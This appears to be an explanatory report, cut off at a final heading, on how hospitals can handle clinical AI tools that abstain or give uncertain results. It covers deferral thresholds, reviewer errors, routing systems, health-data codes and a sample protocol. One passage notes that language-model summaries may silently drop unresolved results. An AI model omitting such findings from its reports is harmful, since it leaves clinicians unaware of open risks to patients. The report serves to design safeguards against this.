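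The 38 children with indeterminate results still got an answer because their doctors already knew how to diagnose autism. Doctors without that training might have had to refer all 38 to specialist centres, and those nearby had typical waits of 180 to 264 days. When the device's result was indeterminate, four of the seven trained doctors were unlikely to recommend it consistently as a replacement for further direct observation.

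The study had no comparison group without the device, so it cannot show whether the abstentions affected the doctors' decisions, as they seem to have done in the respiratory failure experiment. It also had no independent check on the diagnoses, and the doctors saw the device's output before deciding. The device's perfect agreement with them on the other 42 children is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears.

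Of the 254 early prescriptions, 94 produced an indeterminate result, and Cognoa knew the prescriber's final diagnosis for 39 of those children. Specialists provided the reference standard by reviewing the questionnaires and videos without meeting the child. The prescriber agreed with them on 30 of the 39 children. In six of the other nine cases the prescriber diagnosed autism and the specialists did not, and in three it was the other way round.

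Those 39 children were not typical of the indeterminate group. The specialists judged 24 of them (62%) to be autistic, compared with four of the 55 (7%) whose final diagnosis was unknown. Clinicians may have been quicker to record a diagnosis when they found autism, and some of the 55 may still have been waiting for an assessment. The 77% agreement is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the indeterminate group as a whole.

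### Low, moderate and high

Canvas Dx now places each child with an indeterminate result in a low, moderate or high category. Resnik and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Cognoa set the boundaries using 261 children, 26.8% of whom were autistic. Specialists had diagnosed autism in 5% of the low group, 25% of the moderate group and 35% of the high group.

The rates were higher among the early prescriptions, at 12.5%, 32.6% and 56.3%. Autism was twice as common in those children, which would raise the rate in every category. The analysts also based the boundaries for this comparison on where autism was most and least common among the same children, so the categories would probably separate new patients less well.

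The categories could help a clinic decide whom to assess first, but they do not establish whether a child is autistic. Among children with early prescriptions, four of the 32 in the "low" group were autistic, compared with one of the 41 who had a negative result. The "high" label is also easy to misread, because about two thirds of the children in that group were not autistic in the data Cognoa used to set the category boundaries.

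The specialist clinic's results are almost no use for testing the categories. Only six of its 28 children had an indeterminate result, and two of the six were autistic. Resnik and colleagues report four children in the high category but write that "both" high cases had autism, so either half or all of the high group was autistic, depending on which count is right.

### The manufacturer's part in the research

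Cognoa took part in most of this research. Its chief executive, Sharief Taraman, co-wrote the first accuracy study and the primary care study. Its co-founder Dennis Wall, who sits on its board and owns its stock, co-wrote the first accuracy study and the analysis of early prescriptions. That analysis had three other authors, two of them Cognoa employees. Cognoa sponsored the primary care study and paid for the devices, though an independent third party first analyzed the study's data before the company's leaders could see them.

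The specialist clinic study lists only a university and a hospital as affiliations. It is also by far the smallest study, and the specialists making the diagnoses could see the device's output. The first study is stronger in this respect because its specialists could not see the output, but 286 of the 711 children who enrolled did not finish, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in a review of digital mental health products in *Digital Mental Health*, advise clinicians to treat FDA authorisation as permission to sell a product, not as evidence that it works in practice.

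### What an AI tool may lack

Prenatal and cervical screening both follow an inconclusive result with a test that supplies new information. Diagnostic testing in pregnancy examines the chromosomes themselves, and an HPV test looks for the virus. Running the same language model again on the same notes, or running a different one, is more like taking a second smear. Clinicians have the same limitation if they reread the notes without examining the patient.

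Only some diseases have a cheap second test. For autism, the next step is a full assessment, and families at the Washington clinic were waiting more than a year for one at the time of the study. For pulmonary embolism, doctors can use a blood test called D-dimer, which detects fragments of broken-down clots. A normal result can rule out an embolism in patients whose chance of having one is low or moderate, but patients at high risk still need a scan. The man with the swollen calf might therefore need a scan whatever his blood test shows.

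A hospital also needs to know how likely disease is after its own tool abstains. The prenatal and cervical figures come from thousands of patients and apply fairly well across laboratories because the methods are similar. A hospital using a language model may have to re-estimate this likelihood whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Finally, somebody is usually waiting for a screening result. A pregnant woman who has given blood expects to hear back, and a laboratory that reports ASC-US can start the HPV test itself. But when a language model runs in the background on every emergency patient's notes, the patient may not know about it and the doctor may not have requested it, so nobody may be waiting for a result if it abstains. Where a suitable second test exists, the hospital could order it automatically after an abstention, as the cervical laboratories do after ASC-US.

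## Which cases should go to human review, and at what cost?

Reviewing a case takes a clinician's time, and the clinician can still be wrong, so a hospital needs a way to decide which cases are worth reviewing. The two thresholds described earlier apply a rule that Chow published in 1970: a tool should abstain when answering would cost more, on average, than passing the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for two possible answers in which every mistake costs 1. If passing a case on costs 0.2, the tool should abstain on every patient whose estimated probability of disease is between 20% and 80%.

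The rule becomes more general when each kind of mistake has its own cost. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *M* the cost of a missed case, *F* the cost of a false alarm (sending a healthy person for a confirmatory test) and *R* the cost of a review. On average, a negative result costs *pM* and a confirmatory test costs (1 − *p*)*F*. If reviews are always right, review is therefore the cheapest option when *p* is between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*. With invented costs of 50 for a missed case, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, this range is 0.02 to 0.50. The lower limit was 0.05 in the earlier example, where a missed case cost 20, so the more harmful a missed case is, the lower the probability of disease at which a hospital should start reviewing patients.

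*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the tool's probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. Errors in the probabilities matter less when they leave a patient on the correct side of each threshold. If the review band runs from 2% to 50%, for example, a patient is sent to review whether their chance is 10% or 30%. Small errors near the lower threshold can still do harm, because a tool that reports 1% for patients whose true chance is 4% will dismiss people who should have had a review.

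The 2018 paper proposes using limits when the costs are unknown. The user sets one cap on the share of people with the disease for whom the tool may abstain and another for people without it, then looks for the most accurate tool that stays within both. A hospital may find it easier to agree on these caps than on how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one missed embolism.

### When reviewers miss disease

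Chow's rule gives review a fixed cost, as if the reviewer never made a mistake. Suppose instead that reviewers miss 30% of patients with the disease. That rate isn't especially pessimistic, since clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment missed 42% of needed treatments after the AI abstained. The table shows the expected costs for a patient with a 12.9% chance of disease, which is the average for patients with an uncertain result in the 1,000-patient example.

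| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Treat the result as negative | 0.129 × 50 = 6.5 |
| Review that never misses disease | 1 |
| Review that misses 30% of disease | 1 + (0.3 × 0.129 × 50) = 2.9 |
| Confirmatory test without a review | 0.871 × 2 = 1.7 |

Even a poor review is much better than ignoring the result, but going straight to the test would be better for this patient. Review becomes cheaper again only if reviewers miss fewer than about 11.5% of disease cases.

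A 30% miss rate also narrows the band of patients worth reviewing, from 2–50% to about 3–6%. A review then costs 1 + 15*p*, which is less than the cost of a negative result (50*p*) only when *p* is above 1/35, and less than the cost of a test only when *p* is below 1/17.

These figures depend heavily on the test. A false-alarm cost of 2 might suit a blood test, but the cost might be 10 for a test that involves radiation or a wait of months for a specialist. Testing this patient directly would then cost 8.7, so the imperfect review would be the better choice. The calculation also assumes that the test is always right and that reviewers never order it for a healthy patient.

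A hospital needs to know how often its reviewers miss disease in the cases sent to them for review. Their usual miss rate may be too low an estimate, because in an ovarian ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues, the cases the model was uncertain about were also harder for doctors.

Adding the model's errors to the doctors' errors, as that study did, can identify the best number of cases to refer. Suppose a model makes 110 errors on 1,000 patients and doctors make 100. On the 200 patients where the model is least certain, it makes 70 errors and the doctors make 40. Referring only those 200 leaves 40 errors by the model and 40 by the doctors, or 80 in total. If the doctors also took over the 500 patients where the model is most certain, and made 30 errors where the model makes 10, the total would rise to 100.

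Konuk and colleagues found such a "sweet spot" in their data, but its position varied. At hospitals familiar to the model, joint performance peaked with the model answering 95% of cases under one method of estimating certainty and 60% under another. Unfamiliar hospitals and scanners required more referrals. A hospital should therefore set the threshold using data from its own patients. On unfamiliar scanners, the joint system's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of the model or the doctors alone, and it used 75% less of the doctors' time. These results combine the model's answers with 66 doctors' assessments of the same patients, so they do not show how a doctor behaves after receiving a referral.

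### When the queue is longer than the day

If a tool abstains on 15.5% of patients, as in the 1,000-patient example, a department that screens 40 patients a day will have about six to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about an hour.

Six reviews a day is only an average. If abstentions occur independently, about one day in six will have nine or more, which would take at least an hour and a half. A doctor with exactly one hour a day can do six reviews, but 6.2 arrive on average, so after 30 days the backlog will average at least six patients, and probably more, because spare time on a quiet day cannot be saved for a busy one. A change in the records can also overwhelm the reviewers. At the hospital with very short routine notes, the same tool abstained on 42.5% of patients. At that rate, 40 patients a day would produce 17 reviews and nearly three hours of work.

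Patients waiting for a review usually get the same care as patients with a negative result. A few days' delay may do little harm in an autism assessment, but for the man with the swollen calf, a review the next morning could be too late.

Reviewers could work faster, but they would probably miss more. Suppose cutting each review from ten minutes to five halves its cost to 0.5 but raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%. For a patient with a 12.9% chance of disease, the expected cost then rises from 1.6 to 2.4.

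Narrowing the band of probabilities sent to review is a more controlled way to shorten the queue. When time is short, each review displaces another, so it costs more than the ten minutes it takes. If the cost of a review rises from 1 to 1.5 and reviewers are always right, the band narrows to between 3% and 25%. Patients above 25% go straight to the test, and those below 3% get a negative result. At a cost of 2, the band disappears, because a review costs as much as testing a healthy person.

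The patients most likely to have the disease don't necessarily gain the most from a review. Suppose a perfect review costs 1 and a test that comes back negative costs 2. For a patient with a 40% chance of disease, going straight to the test has an expected cost of 1.2, so the review saves only 0.2. For a patient with a 4% chance, the expected cost is 1.92 and the review saves 0.92. Patients at the top of the band should therefore skip the review queue when the test is readily available. Otherwise they should be reviewed first, because waiting is most dangerous for them.

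A stricter accuracy target can make the human review queue much longer. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (2024), Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues used scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to set thresholds for a model that checks head CTs for serious abnormalities. The user chooses what share of positive and negative results must be correct, and the model abstains whenever it cannot meet those targets. The table shows one version's results on 827 carefully labelled scans, with a 65% target for positive results.

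| Target for correct negative results | Abstention rate | Negative results actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| 96% | 11.1% | 92.5% |
| 97% | 24.4% | 94.7% |

Raising the target by two percentage points multiplied the abstentions by 12. For 40 patients a day, that would increase reviews from about one to ten. Another version of the method abstained on 62% of scans at the 97% target. The model also fell short of every target in the table. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the scans used to set the thresholds, whose less careful labels had probably omitted some abnormalities.

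In theory, too, near-perfect accuracy requires many abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes an idealised program that starts with a list of possible rules, one of which is always right, and learns the true answer after each case. With 1,000 rules and no mistakes allowed, the program may have to abstain up to 999 times before it finds the right rule. If one mistake is allowed, the limit falls to 63. Real diagnostic tools are not guaranteed to have a perfect rule on their list, but a hospital that allows no errors should still expect to review a large share of its patients.

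### Three ways to route a case

Researchers have proposed several systems for deciding which cases need human review and what the reviewer should see. These systems include CoDoC from Google, guided deferral from the University of Oxford, and ensemble monitoring from Stanford.

| | What triggers closer human attention | What the person sees | Human decisions in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Clinicians are more often right at this confidence score | The scan without the AI result | Past readings by clinicians |
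| Guided deferral | The model's probability is close to 50% | The report, then the model's answer and reasons | Live answers from 20 non-specialists |
| Ensemble monitoring | Other models disagree with the tool | The scan, the AI result and a confidence grade | None: reviewers assumed always right |

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier preprint on CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. It explains how CoDoC decides when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic tool's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the tool and the clinician are right at each score, and defers where the clinician does better. It therefore doesn't need Chow's assumption that human review is perfect. However, its formula trades sensitivity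 against specificity without accounting for the clinician's time.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer. Two readers normally interpret each mammogram there, and a third sometimes settles the result. According to the preprint's abstract, adding CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, while finding as many cancers. But the specificities in its results table, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth.

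The preprint also describes replacing double reading with CoDoC and a single reader as more accurate, for 15% of one reader's workload. The gain was in specificity, while sensitivity at that setting was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. A hospital that gives a missed cancer much more weight than a false alarm might not call this an improvement.

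For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial tools. No rule based on the confidence scores could have significantly improved the other two. The amount of data required is another limit. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC needs a few hundred examples, but the English version learned from 12,169 cases, only 243 of them cancers. At that rate, 300 cases would include about six cancers, too few to estimate how often clinicians miss them.

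Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical". The radiologists had read the mammograms years earlier, during ordinary screening. In a real service, they would see only the deferred mammograms, know that the tool could not decide on them, and find cancer at a different rate from usual. Any of these differences could change how well they read.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, applied guided deferral to written reports. They trained a small language model to read reports of spinal MRI scans and identify narrowing at six levels of the lower back. The model writes a probability that narrowing is present, with one reason it might be and one reason it might not. A separate classifier also estimates this probability from the language model's internal activity.

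The written probability was a poor basis for deciding what to defer. On average it differed from the observed frequency by 27 percentage points, compared with one point for the internal estimate. Even the one-point figure understates the internal estimate's error on harder cases, because about 95% of the answers were "no narrowing" and these easy cases dominated the average. When Strong and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer, higher probabilities, its error rose to eight points, which could easily put a patient on the wrong side of a 2% threshold.

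Their deferral rule measures how far the probability is from 50%, and each hospital sets the cut-off according to its resources and tolerance for risk. This suits tasks where false positives and false negatives are equally serious. For pulmonary embolism, the rule could treat a patient with a 10% probability as a fairly confident negative, although the cost calculation above would send that patient to review.

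The ensemble method addresses a different problem. Hospitals often use commercial AI with little monitoring, and clinicians have to judge for themselves which results to trust, according to a later policy brief by Cheuy, Na and colleagues. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five extra models to look for bleeding on head CT. The share of the five that agree with the commercial tool determines whether the radiologist should have increased, similar or decreased confidence in its result. When confidence is decreased, the suggested action is to set the AI result aside and read the scan as usual.

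All five models agreed with a wrong result from the tool on 138 of 2,919 scans. These cases make up 23% of the tool's 592 errors, although the paper calls them a small percentage, at 4% of scans. The published counts also imply that the tool missed 532 of the 1,315 scans with bleeding, and that all five models agreed with 117 of those misses. In those 117 cases, the system would have encouraged the radiologist to trust a false negative.

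Fang and colleagues compared the improvement in accuracy with the burden of false alarms, meaning flagged results that were correct. For negative results in a group where 5% of patients had bleeding, accuracy rose by 0.41% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%, so they judged the burden too high. That judgment gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed bleed. Finding each missed bleed would take between four and five reviews, which is well worth it if missing a bleed is as bad as doing 50 reviews. The calculation assumes that radiologists are right about every flagged scan, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

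It is also unclear which department would benefit most. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports a clear gain for negative results when 30% of scans show bleeding, a rate it associates with emergency departments. But at the paper's own hospital, 35% of inpatient scans and only 6.5% of emergency scans showed bleeding, which suggests that inpatient wards would benefit more.

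### Should the reviewer see which way the model leans?

The Oxford pilot study offers some evidence for showing reviewers the model's answer. Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. They answered first, and if they disagreed with the model, they saw its answer and reasons and could change their minds. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

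The study had no group that reconsidered without seeing the model's reasons, so it cannot show how much those reasons helped. Participants who agreed with the model moved straight on, so any mistake they shared with it went uncorrected. They were not clinicians and had no patients waiting.

In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, adding the model's prediction cancelled most of the benefit of telling people that the model had deferred. One difference is that the Oxford participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. This probably protects against automation bias, because the reviewer has already examined the evidence. It also takes longer, so a hospital that adopts it should allow more than ten minutes for some reviews.

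Konuk and colleagues tested another way to keep the opinions separate. The model and a less experienced doctor assessed each patient independently. If they disagreed or the model abstained, an expert decided. Performance was more stable than when the model read first and referred only its uncertain cases, but at least one doctor had to assess every patient.

If the cost calculation sets the review band at 2% to 50%, every referred patient has an estimated probability of disease below even odds. A label such as "leans negative" would therefore appear on all of them and wouldn't help the reviewer tell them apart. Worse, it would encourage the reviewer to dismiss patients whom the hospital chose to review because even a small chance of disease was too dangerous to ignore. If the screen shows anything, it should show the probability next to the threshold for further action, preferably after the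 reviewer has recorded a judgment.

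## What should the written guidance say?

Written guidance must specify who follows up an uncertain result, by when, and how their colleagues will know it has been done. If the hospital that treated the man with the swollen calf had no such guidance, neither of his doctors broke a rule.

Monnerat's *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?* summarises a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article that recommends, among other things, defining who reviews flagged outputs and how fast. A usable protocol needs several other items too.

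### What the protocol should settle

The protocol should quote and define every message the tool can show instead of an answer, because messages with different causes need different responses.

The guidance should name one role to receive each code, such as "the emergency doctor responsible for the patient". Someone holds that role at every hour, as long as each handover passes it on. A named person may be on holiday, and members of a group such as "the emergency team" may each assume that somebody else will act. A technical fault should go to an engineer as well as the doctor, because the engineer can repair the server but cannot examine the patient.

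The time limit for resolving an uncertain output should depend on how quickly the disease can cause harm. A clock time such as 16:00 is clearer than "within an hour", because a doctor who takes over at 15:40 may not know when the hour began. The limit should also include an event, such as "before the patient leaves the department". Otherwise a patient could go home undiagnosed at 15:20, 40 minutes before the limit.

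The protocol must also state when the time limit starts. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises doctors to ask whether a tool's outputs arrive in real time, after a delay or in batches. If a tool processes records every four hours, a one-hour limit that starts with the result allows a wait of up to five hours. Starting the limit when the tool receives the records avoids this.

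Zikos and colleagues suggest that each unit set its own thresholds for acting on uncertainty, since an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic face different risks. Setting time limits by unit makes sense too. They also suggest a looser threshold for specialists than for trainees. That could make a shared record confusing, because the same patient might appear as "uncertain" when a trainee logs in and "negative" when a consultant does. One threshold for each tool and patient group would be safer.

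"Review the case" is too vague as a minimum action, because a doctor could do it by glancing at the screen. The protocol should require the doctor to assess the patient independently, obtain a named item or order a named test. Waiting can be a proper action when the diagnosis depends on a trend, and Zikos and colleagues include it in their framework. But the doctor has to record when they will look at the case again, or nobody can tell a decision to wait from a forgotten case.

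Some deadlines will pass without anyone acting, so the protocol needs a default. For a disease with a cheap and harmless test, the software could order the test automatically, as laboratories do with inconclusive cervical smears. Testing for pulmonary embolism can require a CT scan, which involves radiation and usually an injection of dye, so those cases should probably go to a more senior doctor instead. Whatever the default, the result must stay marked "uncertain" in the meantime.

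A disposition is the recorded decision that closes the case, including who made it and when. The protocol should list the permitted dispositions, such as "embolism excluded by scan" or "embolism unlikely after examination". The list should not include "test ordered", because if ordering a test closes the case, a test that nobody performs will go unnoticed, just as the original uncertain result did.

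Patients who may leave before anyone resolves an uncertain result need to know about it, because they might be the only ones to notice that nobody has followed up. The explanation should include the next step, whom to contact and which symptoms they should return for. If the doctor resolves the result during the visit, an ordinary explanation of the tests may be enough, unless local rules require staff to mention the AI.

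Finally, the protocol has to work when staff are absent or computers are down. Each role needs a deputy. During an outage, staff have to know that the tool is down, because an empty worklist otherwise looks like a quiet day. According to the AMA guide, a vague account of how clinicians will work during downtime is a reason to question the vendor further.

The guidance should also name who is responsible for the backlog after an outage. Running the tool late on patients who are still in the hospital is fairly simple. Late results for patients who have gone home may require a phone call and a return visit, so the hospital should assign that follow-up before anyone processes the backlog.

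### Shortcuts to forbid

Staff should never record an "uncertain" result as negative or leave the field blank. In the 1,000-patient example, recording uncertain results as negative tripled the number of missed cases. Staff are most tempted to do either when a form offers only "positive" and "negative", so the hospital has to change the form as well as write the rule.

The guidance should require a disposition before anyone closes a case. Many systems have an "acknowledge" button, and a busy doctor can clear a long list with it in seconds. Acknowledging a result shows that someone saw it, but a colleague may also need to know what that person decided.

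The guidance should also forbid re-running the model until it gives an answer, since this can remove the warning without adding any information about the patient. Asking a different model about the same notes should count as re-running.

### When a repeat run is allowed

Running the tool again makes sense when the input has changed or the first run failed for a technical reason. A missing blood test result may have arrived, for example, or someone may have corrected a letter filed under the wrong patient. Some tools run several times by design and combine the answers under a fixed rule, and the protocol can treat this as one run.

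A protocol that accepted three matching answers as proof would still be unsafe. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, specialists rated recommendations for 45 complex cases of blood cancer. Language models working without the agent's guidelines and past cases showed a "stable but wrong" pattern, giving answers that were consistent between runs but agreed poorly with the hospital's cancer specialists.

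Every run needs its own record of the time, the model version, who requested it and what had changed. A later result should never overwrite an earlier one. If two runs on the same input disagree and neither is positive, the case stays uncertain. A positive result needs action even if someone obtained it by breaking the rule, because in most emergencies a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm.

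When the input changes, the new result becomes the current one, but a clinician still has to close the case. Suppose the man with the swollen calf has a normal clotting test, and the model's output changes from "uncertain" to "negative". If his doctor thinks an embolism is likely, he still needs a scan. The doctor should record that judgment separately and leave the model's output unedited.

### How health-data standards represent a non-answer

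The protocol's codes are useful only if they stay intact when results move between computer systems. Many hospitals exchange results in the FHIR format, which is maintained by the standards organisation HL7. HL7's *Resource Observation*, part of the draft for FHIR's sixth release, describes one field for a result's value and another for the reason a value is absent. A record can give a reason only if it has no value, so a hospital has to decide whether to record "uncertain" as a value or as the reason a value is absent.

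HL7's commentary allows an inconclusive blood test to be recorded in two ways. The test can have "inconclusive" among its possible values, or the record can leave the value empty and give a reason. Because both are allowed, HL7 says the organisations exchanging results need to agree on how to interpret them.

Storing an abstention as a value seems safer, because a screen that displays only values still shows it. This also matches laboratory practice. In HL7's *absent data example*, a discussion about the standard's wording, one commenter notes that a laboratory that can't determine a result will almost always report that. For some urine and blood-cell counts, however, laboratories send no record when the count is zero. Clinicians used to this could easily take a missing AI result to mean "nothing found".

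A blank can also mislead software. When a record's name states a finding, such as "abdominal tenderness", and the value is missing, FHIR's default interpretation is that the patient has the finding. If an abstention is stored as a blank under "pulmonary embolism", a doctor could therefore read it as negative while software processes it as positive. HL7 also discourages true/false fields for most results, because they have no place for "unknown".

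Another field holds an interpretation of the result. HL7's *ObservationInterpretationDetected* defines "equivocal" as a test that ran successfully but gave a borderline result. "Indeterminate" is broader, and is the right term when, for example, the specimen was degraded. "Not detected" would be the wrong code for an abstention, because HL7 classes it as a kind of negative.

The protocol has to use one term for uncertain outputs everywhere. An example list from HL7 contains six codes with nearly the same meaning, including "uncertain", "inconclusive", "indeterminate" and "indeterminate result". If two departments choose different codes, a search for one will miss the other department's cases.

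HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2025) lists 15 codes for absent values, including "error", "not performed" and "temporarily unknown", but none describes low confidence. "Asked but declined" is a poor fit for a model's safety refusal because a reader would probably think the patient had declined. HL7 allows additional codes where the list has no suitable one. The table shows one possible scheme, which is not part of the standard.

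| Non-answer | Value | Interpretation or reason for absence |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Uncertain | Equivocal |
| Missing information | Uncertain | Indeterminate; a note names the missing item |
| Conflicting evidence | Uncertain | Indeterminate; a note names both sources |
| Outside the tool's scope | None | Not performed; a note gives the exclusion |
| Unreadable input | None | Local code: "input unreadable" |
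| Safety refusal | None | Local code: "model refused" |
| Technical failure | None | Error |
| No output at all | None | Not performed; a checking program adds the record |

The notes matter because the codes are broad. One example from HL7 records a specimen as unsatisfactory, with a note that the tube broke in transit and the sample leaked. A reader then knows that another sample will probably solve the problem. A note such as "Server timed out at 14:10" would be equally useful after a failed AI run.

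FHIR can also link a new result to the one that prompted it. HL7 uses "repeat" for the same test with the same settings and "re-run" for the same test with different settings. Running the model again after a blood test arrives fits "repeat", even though the input has changed, so the reason field should name the blood test. FHIR added this link in its fifth release, so a hospital using an older release will have to store the information elsewhere.

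Medical images use a different standard, DICOM, which has a similar problem with empty results. According to DICOM (2024), when analysis software for mammograms lists no findings, all its algorithms may have succeeded, some may have failed or all may have failed. The software's output distinguishes these cases with a code, such as "All algorithms succeeded; without findings" in an example from DICOM (2026). A viewer that displays the findings but not the code will show the same empty list for a normal mammogram and a complete failure.

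Even that code may not show that an analysis never began. The DICOM (2026) format for chest images groups algorithms by success or failure and omits those that nobody attempted to run, so the hospital needs its own list of expected analyses.

### What the software must do

The hospital needs a separate task for each uncertain result, with an owner and a deadline, because a result code does not assign work to anyone. HL7's draft discourages using a result's status to track background tasks, and HL7 has deprecated the interpretation code "Hold for Medical Review".

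The task should stay on the worklist until someone records a disposition. Opening the notes, dismissing an alert or moving the patient to another ward should not remove it. If a doctor tries to discharge the patient first, the software should prompt the doctor to record one. An emergency transfer cannot be delayed for this step, so the doctor needs a way to hand the open task to a named colleague at the receiving hospital.

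Handover lists should include open cases automatically, so that even if a doctor types "AI screen clear", the line above it will show an unresolved result and a deadline. Discharge summaries and referral letters should also include the result and its disposition.

Summaries written by a language model need particular care because the model may omit an unresolved result to make the text smoother. Barone and colleagues recommend checking that a summary preserves dates, conditional findings and disagreements between sources. A hospital can test this by having the model summarise records that contain uncertain results and counting how many of those results are kept in the summaries.

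Some products have a formal step for human approval. IHE, an organisation that specifies how medical systems work together, published a trial-use supplement on assessing AI results (IHE, 2025). In a diagram by Kammerer (2025), a person assesses the AI's findings before the hospital distributes signed-off results. A buyer should ask whether this step also appears when the tool abstains, since there may then be no finding to approve.

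### A sample protocol

The following page is an illustration. The hospital, codes and time limits are invented, and nobody has tested the protocol on patients.

| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Tool and patients | A language model that checks the notes of adults in the emergency department for pulmonary embolism (PE). Protocol version 1, for model version 3.2. |
| U1: evidence unclear | Examine the patient and estimate the chance of PE with the department's usual score. Order a D-dimer blood test or a scan as the score indicates. |
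| U2: information missing | Assess the patient now, as for U1. Obtain the item named on the screen. If PE is likely, order a scan without waiting for it. |
| U3: records conflict | Assess the patient now, as for U1. Check the original source and correct the record. |
| N1: outside the tool's scope | Give usual care. The tool has not checked this patient. |
| N2: tool failed, refused, could not read the notes or sent no output | Give usual care. The nurse in charge reports the fault. |
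| Who acts | The emergency doctor responsible for the patient. Pass open cases to a named doctor at handover. |
| Time limit for U codes | At once if the patient is unstable. Otherwise within one hour of the notes reaching the tool, and always before the patient leaves. |
| If nobody acts | The software alerts the consultant in charge, who decides within 30 minutes. The result stays "uncertain". |
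| Dispositions | PE confirmed. PE excluded by test. PE unlikely after examination (give the reason). Patient declined or left (give the follow-up). Record your name and the time. |
| Repeat runs | Only after new or corrected information, or a repaired fault. Keep every result. |
| What to tell the patient | "A computer check for clots in the lung could not give an answer. That does not tell us whether you have one. A doctor will decide which tests you need." If the patient leaves before the case is closed, give a contact number and warning symptoms. |
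| Absence and downtime | The senior registrar covers for the consultant. During an outage, the nurse in charge informs all staff, and every patient gets usual care. |
| Never | Record a non-answer as negative or blank. Close a U case without a disposition. Re-run the tool until it answers. |
| Owner and review | The department's safety lead reviews this page after three months and before any change to the model or prompt. |

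N codes have no separate deadline because the tool has added nothing, and the department already has a way of assessing breathless patients. This is safe only while doctors continue to look for embolism themselves. If they start relying on the tool to flag it, an N code will need the same deadline and disposition as a U code.

The one-hour limit could be unrealistic at night. With about six abstentions a day, the doctors might review most of them on time, but several could arrive in the same hour as a major emergency. A department should set the limit for its worst ordinary shift and check that the consultant could handle the cases that exceed it.

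The required assessment will be short for many patients. The model runs on every patient's notes, so it may abstain on someone with a sprained wrist. The doctor can examine that patient as usual and choose "PE unlikely after examination". If closing an obvious case takes more than a few clicks, staff will soon look for a shortcut.

### Two messages compared

A tool can display the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians who saw a similar message in the respiratory failure experiment missed more treatments than they had without AI. The tool's message does not name the disease or set a deadline. "You" could be anyone who opens the record, so an evening doctor may assume it means the night doctor.

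An alternative is "not assessed; disease not excluded; clinician to decide by 16:00". This contradicts the reading that the patient is clear, and it sets a time when a colleague can check that the decision has been made. The wording is untested and could have unwanted effects. Doctors might respond to "disease not excluded" by scanning more healthy patients, or they might stop noticing the phrase after seeing it every day.

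The alternative could be more precise. "Not assessed" is wrong if the model read the notes and had low confidence, and "clinician" does not identify who should act. For the man with the swollen calf, a better version, also untested, might be "No AI result for pulmonary embolism: clotting test missing. Embolism not excluded. Emergency doctor to decide by 16:00."

New wording may not help if the problem is that other scores on the screen distract clinicians. To find out, researchers could randomly assign the messages to cases with known diagnoses and count both missed and unnecessary treatments. Few hospitals could do this alone, because detecting a fall in missed treatments from 42% to 31% would take roughly 300 decisions per message on patients who need treatment, and more if each clinician judged several cases.

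### Writing and piloting the guidance

The people who will use the protocol should help write it, including night doctors, nurses, the staff who maintain the record system and someone who can speak for patients. A consultant who works mostly in the daytime may not know that no one on the night shift fills a role the protocol relies on.

The group can then carry out a hazard analysis by following an uncertain result from the tool to the final decision, asking what could go wrong at each step, and adding a control for each serious problem. They can test the controls with simulated patients in a training copy of the record system.

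| Hazard | Control | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Another system turns an unfamiliar code into a blank | Display unfamiliar codes as "result needs checking" | Send each code to the discharge summary and read what arrives |
| A doctor reads "uncertain" as negative | State that the disease is not excluded | Ask a doctor new to the tool to manage the patient |
| The responsible doctor goes off duty | Require a named doctor to accept each open case | Create a case 20 minutes before a shift change |
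| The missing test never arrives | Keep the deadline whether or not it arrives | Withhold the test until the deadline has passed |

These tests are good at exposing faults but cannot show that faults are rare. If staff handle 20 simulated cases without losing one, the true rate of lost cases could still be as high as 14% (95% confidence limit). Staff may also be more careful when they know someone is watching.

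Before showing results to clinicians, the hospital can run the tool silently to see how often and when it abstains. In the blood cancer study, the agent ran silently for one month, on 64 consecutive cases. At about six abstentions a day, an emergency department would collect roughly 180 in 30 days, enough to show whether they cluster at night or on particular wards.

The next step can be a live pilot on one ward or shift, with a named person who has the authority to stop it. The group should revise the protocol after the pilot, after any serious incident and before the supplier changes the model or its thresholds. Each version needs a number and a date so that anyone investigating a missed case can tell which rules applied.

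### What current rules and professional guidance require

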